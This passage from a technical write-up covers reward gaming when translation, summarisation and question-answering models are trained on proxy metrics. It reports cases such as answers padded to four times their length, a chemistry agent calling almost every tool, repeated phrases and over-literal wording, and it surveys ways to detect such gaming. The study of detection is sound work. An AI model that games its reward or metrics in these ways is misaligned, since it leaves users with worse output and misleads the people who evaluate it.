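| Rubric coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% |
| Coverage plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% |
| F1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% |

With the coverage reward, answers became nearly four times as long, and the judge almost always preferred the original model's. The damage was milder on science questions, with a preference rate of 38.6%. Adding the two general criteria, which penalized padding and false claims, had little effect, probably because two more items carry little weight in a long list.

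Ryu and colleagues also found a way to discourage repetition. Each rubric point has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it. A second sentence making the same point therefore halves the credit for the first, and sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary. WALAR's published F1 formula rewards repetition, because a repeated translation can earn additional links.

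*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes an even simpler case, with no judge, in which a model learns to call software tools to answer chemistry questions. When the reward counted only how many of the required calls the model made, the model made 98% of them by calling almost everything. It averaged 18.3 calls per question, about half of them repeats, when only 3.15 were needed. In 97% of cases it used up its allowance without giving an answer. With any of three rewards based on F1, it made about three calls per question and always finished.

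### Where does the comparison with alignment scores break down?

In all these cases the proxy measured only part of the target, and the exploit affected a part it did not measure. Strong optimisation was not harmful in itself. In Roit and colleagues' experiment, the weaker drift penalty allowed more optimisation and produced more faithful summaries than the stronger one, which reached only 39.0% on the human rating of support. More optimisation could still improve the summaries before the reward's errors outweighed its guidance.

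Summarisation and translation systems can both copy easily, because they already have the source text as input. A copied sentence can be a usable summary, but a copied source word is usually useless to a reader who doesn't know the source language. Copying is also easier to catch in translation, where a language check can detect much of it. A summary is normally in the same language as its source, so this check doesn't help, and designers have to decide how much copying is acceptable.

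The source text also gives a translation a clearer standard for what to include. An answer to a medical question has no source text, so someone has to write a rubric and judge whether each sentence is needed. The same standard makes brevity less acceptable in translation. Dropping where the astronauts landed improved a summary but would be an omission in a translation.

The systems also differ in how much they cover before training. The medical model covered less than a quarter of the rubric, so it could gain a lot by writing more. A competent translation system already covers most of its source, so much of what it can still gain may come from over-literal wording. The captioning, summarisation and question-answering studies report only exploits that are much easier to notice than this, such as repeated phrases, broken sentences and answers four times the normal length.

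## How can gaming be detected?

None of the teams that trained on alignment scores set out to catch gaming, but other researchers have tried most of the tools for detecting it. A team can apply these tools in order of effort, from scores that a computer calculates for every checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to having people read the final checkpoint's translations.

### Plot the reward against a measure outside it

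At each checkpoint, the team translates the same set of sentences and scores the translations twice, once with the alignment score used in training and once with a held-out measure that played no part in training, selecting data or choosing outputs. The main warning sign is an alignment score that keeps rising while the held-out measure levels off or falls. The team should plot both scores separately for each language direction, because an average can hide a collapse in one direction, as it did when He et al. trained on a quality-estimation metric.

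When two metrics diverge, the same pattern can have opposite explanations. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) had language models of five sizes draft up to 1,024 translations of each sentence and kept the draft with the highest quality-estimation score. In language pairs with plentiful data, the learned metrics kept rising with the number of drafts, while BLEU and chrF++ peaked at 16 to 32 and then declined.

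This would have been a false alarm. Four bilingual annotators scored English-to-Japanese translations, and at every model size they rated the best of 1,024 drafts above a single draft, by 5 to 23 points out of 100. They rated the 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 drafts above the 14-billion-parameter model with one (67.4 against 60.2), although no smaller model had a higher BLEU score than a larger one. The annotators scored only 50 sentences per model size and no translations chosen from between 1 and 1,024 drafts, so quality may have dipped slightly after 32 drafts.

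In English-to-Icelandic translation, the learned metrics also rose steadily, while BLEU and chrF++ fell for every model except the largest. The falling scores signalled a real problem, as the selected translations often mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. None of the learned metrics penalised this enough to stop their scores from rising.

A gap between the alignment and held-out curves is a reason to read translations, starting with those whose alignment score rose most while their held-out score fell. If the team stops training where BLEU peaks, it has used BLEU to choose the model, so BLEU is no longer held out. The final comparison then needs a different measure and new sentences.

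### Check that the other metric is independent

The second curve is useful only if its errors differ from those of the reward. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for using the same metric, or related metrics, both to shape a system and to evaluate it. The paper studies this with nine metrics, in translation between English and German and between English and Chinese.

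In one experiment, researchers trained copies of a 2-billion-parameter model on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen at random or for high scores on one of three quality-estimation metrics. In English-to-Chinese translation, the highest-scoring model on each metric was the one trained on that metric's selection. Scores on most of the other metrics also improved over random selection, so the filtering probably helped, but the researchers could not tell from the scores which filter was best.

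The effect was stronger when the system used a metric to choose its output. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a system generates several translations, here 20, scores each one using the others as references, and outputs the one with the best average score. The table shows English-to-Chinese results. MetricX counts errors here, so lower scores are better.

| Metric that chose the output | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX | chrF |
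|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 38.91 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 | 43.45 |

MetricX scores improved whether the choice was made with COMET or BLEURT, although nobody had optimised for MetricX. Either the translations got better or the three learned metrics share some errors, and these averages do not show which.

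Pombal and colleagues looked for gaming by comparing changes in COMET and chrF on single sentences. When they moved from a 7-billion to a 70-billion-parameter model, an improvement made without using metrics, the two scores changed in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When they instead used COMET to choose the smaller model's output, agreement fell to about 63%, and in roughly a third of sentences COMET rose while chrF fell. Sentences with no change in chrF gained almost 2 COMET points on average. If COMET had not been used to choose the translations, a gain that large would mean that people prefer the new system 95% of the time. Choosing with BLEURT also inflated COMET relative to chrF, though by less. BLEURT and COMET correlate at 0.75 across single translations, so when a team trains on one and reports the other, part of the reported gain still comes from optimising the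 metric.

Comparison with human scores revealed the same distortion. In the 2024 WMT competition, a system that used COMET in this way came first in every language pair on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that use a metric to choose among drafts, and said that human evaluation would replace it.

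A system can also inherit interference from the model it is built on. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models and evaluation metrics do much the same job, and BLEURT went from evaluation metric to reward model within a year. A team that starts from someone else's model should find out which metrics its developers trained on or filtered data with.

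Even an independent metric may respond weakly to the damage that training on an alignment score is likely to cause, such as a loss of fluency. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) finds that a large version of COMETKiwi favors adequacy considerably over fluency, which would make it a poor check for stiff wording.

### Correct the inflated score

Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction, MINTADJUST, which estimates what the inflated metric would have shown without interference:

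1. Take translations from a system that no metric has influenced, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a regression model to predict each translation's COMET score from its other scores.
3. Score the affected system's translations with the other metrics only, and let the regression model predict their COMET scores.
4. Rank the systems by the predicted scores.

The correction needs no human ratings. The researchers tested it on the 2024 competition data, measuring how well a metric's ranking of systems, and the confidence in that ranking, matched those from human ratings. Across all comparisons with the affected system, MINTADJUST and uncorrected COMET both scored 0.828. Against the strongest competitors, MINTADJUST scored 0.685, COMET 0.678, and three other learned metrics about 0.65. The benefit is small, but replacing COMET with another single metric would not have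 helped. The best version of MINTADJUST, which used only metrics that compare the output with a reference translation and was trained on all the unaffected systems, reached 0.866 across all comparisons.

The same idea could work for alignment scores, although Pombal and colleagues tested it only on COMET. A team would use the starting model's translations to learn to predict coverage from other metrics. Suppose translations with certain COMET, BLEU and chrF scores had an average coverage of 0.90 before training, and translations with the same scores have 0.96 afterwards. The other metrics cannot account for the extra 0.06, so those translations are good ones to read.

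### Rescore with a different kind of aligner

Many aligners and learned metrics compare embeddings from similar multilingual models, so they may overrate the same outputs. Checking the outputs with another model's embeddings helps a little, but using another method helps more because its errors have a different source. An older statistical aligner, for example, learns which words tend to occur together in sentences and their translations. It doesn't use embeddings, so a word can't score higher just because its embedding resembles many others.

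Another option is to prompt a language model to list the links. Wastl and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.4-mini. On single sentences, its alignment error rate, where 0 is perfect, was 0.19 for English–French and 0.63 for English–Japanese. On whole documents, it was above 0.93 for all six language pairs. The method therefore suits only sentence-by-sentence scoring, in languages where tests have shown that the model's links closely match human-made ones.

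The two aligners use different scales, so the team first has to compare their scores on ordinary translations. If drafts from the starting model that differ by 5 points on the training aligner usually differ by 3 on the other, then a 5-point gain on the training aligner during training should come with a gain of about 3 on the other. A gain of only 1 there would suggest that the system has learned to exploit the training aligner's errors.

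Rescoring exposes faulty links but not a faulty formula. A word-for-word gloss keeps its perfect F1 under any accurate aligner.

### Count what is cheap to count

Several exploits leave traces that simple programs can count. The measurements below cost almost nothing, so a team can take them at every checkpoint.

| Measurement | What it can expose | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| Output length compared with references | Padding, dropped content | WALAR without its alignment term, whose outputs stayed too long |
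| Share of source words copied, apart from names and numbers | Copying, mixing in the source language | Copying found by Liu and colleagues, who gave no count |
| Language of the whole output | Translation into the wrong language | 92% of outputs when Liu's group trained on MetricX alone |
| Language or script of each word | Mixing in any language | Mixing in the Icelandic outputs of Tan and colleagues, who found it by inspection |
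| Identical outputs and frequent word pairs | Repetition, universal translations | Hotel reviews from the system that Yan and colleagues trained on BLEURT |
| Share of links that cross | Over-literal word order | None in the studies of alignment rewards |

Detecting gaming in the Icelandic case requires checking each word, because the stray words were often Chinese while the source was English. Counting copied source words would have missed the Chinese ones.

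Gaming showed up very clearly in word-pair counts in an experiment by Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), described in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*. They trained a language model to rewrite English sentences so that translation systems would do worse on them. After 2,000 training steps, the model's most common word pairs were about as frequent as those in the original texts, but by step 3,500 the pair "high high" occurred 1,965 times. They kept the earlier checkpoint, judging each one by readability and variety as well as by how far it lowered translation quality.

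The number of crossing links measures how far a translation departs from the source's word order. Two links cross if their words appear in opposite orders in the source and the translation. "The dog does not bite the man" has six links to its German source, and three of the 15 pairs of links cross because "not" comes before "bite", "the" and "man", while "nicht" comes last. The gloss "The dog bites the man not" has no crossings. One sentence proves nothing, but a steady fall in the average number of crossings, to well below that of human translations, would suggest that the system has started to follow the source too closely. Counting crossings will not detect idioms translated literally, because it measures only word order.

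These checks become less informative once they are part of the reward. For example, *PEGRL* (2026), which trains translation systems partly through post-editing, penalises excessively long outputs during training. A normal average length is then weaker evidence that nothing else has gone wrong, because the penalty encourages it.

### Test with wrong translations that keep their links

Alignment scores don't measure how words relate to each other, so a team should test whether its other measures do. Each probe in the test is a pair of translations, one correct and one with a small change that reverses or distorts the meaning but leaves every alignment link in place. The change might swap the subject and object, turn "5 mg" into "50 mg", or move a negation to another clause. The team can confirm that coverage is the same by scoring both versions with the aligner used in training.

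*XQ-MEval* (2026) describes a way to produce many such pairs. GPT-4o inserts one marked error into a correct translation, and native speakers reject the result if anything else has changed. Its error categories are additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated text, so role reversals and the other error types would need new prompts.

The team can then count how often each metric ranks the correct version higher. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) ran a similar test on references. They kept the system's translation fixed, altered the human reference, and recorded how often the altered reference led to a higher score, which ideally would never happen.

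| Change to the reference | chrF | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation added or removed | 6% | 7% | 4% |
| Names replaced | 98% | 27% | 23% |
| Reference in a third language | 0% | 12% | 14% |

Changing the negation nearly always lowered the score, but only slightly. MetricX scores fell by 1.2 points on average, about the weight of one minor error, compared with 9.6 when source text replaced parts of the reference. A few lost negations could easily go unnoticed in an average over a test set. Replaced names were harder to detect. The chrF result is suspicious, though, because the average score rose by 43 points, far more than a few different names should cause. The way the researchers built those references may have contributed.

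Questions about the content can catch such errors more directly. *AskQE* (2025) has a language model write questions about the source, then compares the answers that the source and the translation support. The question "Who does the dog not bite?" would expose a reversal of roles. In a test on naturally occurring errors in biomedical text, the method also helped decide which machine translations to accept. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) recommends language models for flagging critical errors, because general quality metrics often miss distorted facts.

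Probes can test the trained system as well as the metrics. The team records the probabilities the system assigns to the correct and wrong translations before and after training. If the correct translation was 20 times as probable as the wrong one before training and only 5 times as probable afterward, training has weakened a distinction that the reward does not measure, even if the system has not yet produced a wrong translation.

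### Look for missing content without using links

An alignment score is supposed to reduce omissions, and a detector that does not use word links can check whether it has. Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, call their method contrastive conditioning. It deletes a phrase from the source and asks a separate translation model how probable the translation is now. If the translation becomes more probable, it probably never contained the phrase. In their example, a German translation leaves out "after landing", and deleting those words from the English makes the translation more probable. The score is the average log-probability per word or piece of a word:

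score(Y | X) = (1/|Y|) × Σ log p(yᵢ | X, earlier words of Y)

where X is the source and Y the translation. To find additions, the method exchanges the roles of the two texts and deletes phrases from the translation.

Vamvas and Sennrich compared the results with errors that professional annotators had marked.

| Sentences with an omission | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged sentences that had one | 22% | 26% |
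| Share of such sentences that the method flagged | 19% | 62% |

At most 4% of the additions the method flagged were real. The published version also deletes only phrases that contain a noun, main verb, adjective, numeral, adverb or interjection. Its part-of-speech scheme classes "nicht" as a particle, so the method would not check whether a translation of "Der Hund beißt den Mann nicht" had lost the negation.

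A detector with this many false alarms is still useful for comparing checkpoints, but its figures understate any change in omissions. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 Chinese sentences lose content in translation. At the rates above, the method flags 240 sentences, 62 of them correctly. If training halves the omissions, it flags about 219, a drop of only 9%.

More recent detectors are more accurate but less independent of the aligners. For example, the later method by Wastl and colleagues uses the same kind of embeddings as many aligners, so it could share their errors.

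Asking a language model what a translation omits has a different weakness, because models often overlook omissions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) reports that language models perform poorly at identifying text deleted from a document, and do worse when less is missing. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers to vocabulary questions. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters caught 71% and 86% of planted wrong entries but only 10% and 15% of planted omissions. A 72-billion-parameter model caught 38% of the omissions but also proposed more than five unnecessary additions per complete list. Neither study used translations, and GPT-4o-mini's grades did correlate well with omission labels on HalOmi. But omissions there were often large, while a good system's omissions are likely to be small and therefore harder to detect.

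### Write rules for single sentences

A language model judges translations more reliably when it is told what to look for. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on this idea. It contains 3,456 examples in 109 languages, nearly all of them short texts. For each example, contributors wrote the text, a correct translation, and one or more rules that any good translation must satisfy. One English sentence says two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. Its rule for Czech is that the word for "nurse" must not imply they are women.

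The platform accepted an example only if the human translation passed and most of the translation systems tested (up to ten) broke a rule. A second fluent speaker then checked that the example was fair. When a new system is scored, a language model checks each translation against each rule, and the score is the share of examples that pass every rule. The table shows results for a subset of 911 texts, with Gemma 4 checking the rules. The human ratings come from a smaller sample and from annotators who had not yet seen the rules.

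| Translator | Passes all rules | Human rating | MetricX without a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributor | 99.1% | 81.4 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 77.0 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6.7% | 52.9 | 82.5 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 39.4 | 82.8 |

MetricX ranks the four in the opposite order to people. The examples are deliberately difficult, so the metric does better on ordinary text, but it would be a poor guide to whether training has improved a system's translation of such sentences. When Zouhar and colleagues gave language models the rules before asking them to translate, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%, while the MetricX score fell slightly.

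The ranking by rules also depended little on which model did the checking. Rankings by different checkers had an average correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.72 for language models that judged quality in general and 0.35 for standard metrics.

The benchmark is less suitable for the kind of system that teams have trained on alignment scores. The 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB model passes only 2% of the 911 examples, or about 18, so even serious damage from training could hardly lower the number enough for anyone to notice. A team training such a system would do better to use the benchmark's method and write rules for sentences that its starting model usually translates correctly, with special attention to negations, numbers and roles. It should also score a fresh set of the starting model's translations for comparison, because a model that translated a sentence correctly once will sometimes fail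 on a second attempt even without further training.

### Have people mark errors without knowing the system

Human readers remain the best check, provided that they don't know which system produced which translation. Zouhar and colleagues used a contrastive procedure in which each annotator sees several translations of the same source together, marks every error as minor or major, and then gives each translation an overall score. WMT (2026) also announced contrastive human evaluation for its 2026 competition, and planned to evaluate every system rather than drop weak ones based on automatic scores.

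Annotators should record each error's type as well as its severity. An alignment reward may reduce omissions while making the wording stiffer, and a single score would combine the two effects. Scoring by severity alone would favour the trained system, because omissions are often major errors, while annotators almost never mark errors of style as major, as Kim and colleagues found in three years of competition data. The team should therefore count minor errors of style separately.

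The team should sample the sentences at random or, if it wants difficult ones, select them by a third system's scores. This avoids the bias in WAP's evaluation.

Annotators also overlook errors. Vamvas and Sennrich show omissions that three professional annotators all missed. In the evaluation by Zouhar and colleagues, annotators rated Gemini's translations 77.0 at first and 68.1 after reading the rules. A sensible order is to collect unprompted marks first and then ask specific questions, such as whether every number is right.

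Rare errors require far more sentences than most studies have used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in an error rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

sentences from each system. If omissions rise from 10% to 20% of sentences, n is 196. If they rise from 2% to 4%, n is about 1,140. The evaluations of CDR and WAP used 100 sentences each. Finding no errors of some kind in 100 sentences is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

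Annotators need to check fewer sentences if they see both systems' translations of each one. For example, if training introduces an omission in 3% of sentences and removes one from another 1%, raising the omission rate from 2% to 4%, about 780 sentences are enough to detect the increase.

An automatic detector can further reduce how much annotators have to read. In the Chinese example above, the 240 flagged sentences contain 62 of the 100 omissions. Annotators could read all the flagged sentences and a random 240 of the other 760, counting each omission in the random sample about 3.2 times to account for the unread sentences. The team has to flag and weight each system's translations separately, or the detector's errors will bias the comparison.

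### False alarms and gaming that would go unseen

Checks against reference translations can wrongly suggest gaming when the references themselves are flawed. Kim and colleagues found that human references ranked between second and ninth among the systems in the three 2024 WMT evaluations they examined. Over three years, between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. A system that improves on its references may score lower on BLEU, and one that stops copying their additions may seem too brief. A team should also repeat the training with a different random seed before attributing a problem to the reward, since a single unstable run can look like overoptimisation.

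Over-literal wording is the exploit most likely to pass unnoticed. In *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,444 English translations of Chinese social media posts. In one post, someone asks how much an item cost, using the word for "metre" as slang for money. xCOMET gave the translation "how many meters of this did you buy" a score of 0.88. On average, it scored translations with severe errors at 0.74 and those without errors at 0.57. The researchers attribute this to literal translation, which stays close to the source wording and is common among the severe errors. Slang is an extreme case, and the researchers balanced the sample across quality levels, so bad translations were more common than usual.

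A system that had learned to translate this way would pass nearly every test described here. Its coverage would rise under any competent aligner, and its score on a learned metric might rise too. Length, language and repetition would look normal, and an omission detector would find nothing missing. BLEU might fall a little, but it also fell in cases where people saw no harm. The problem could still be caught if an annotator who knows the slang read a sample that happened to contain some.
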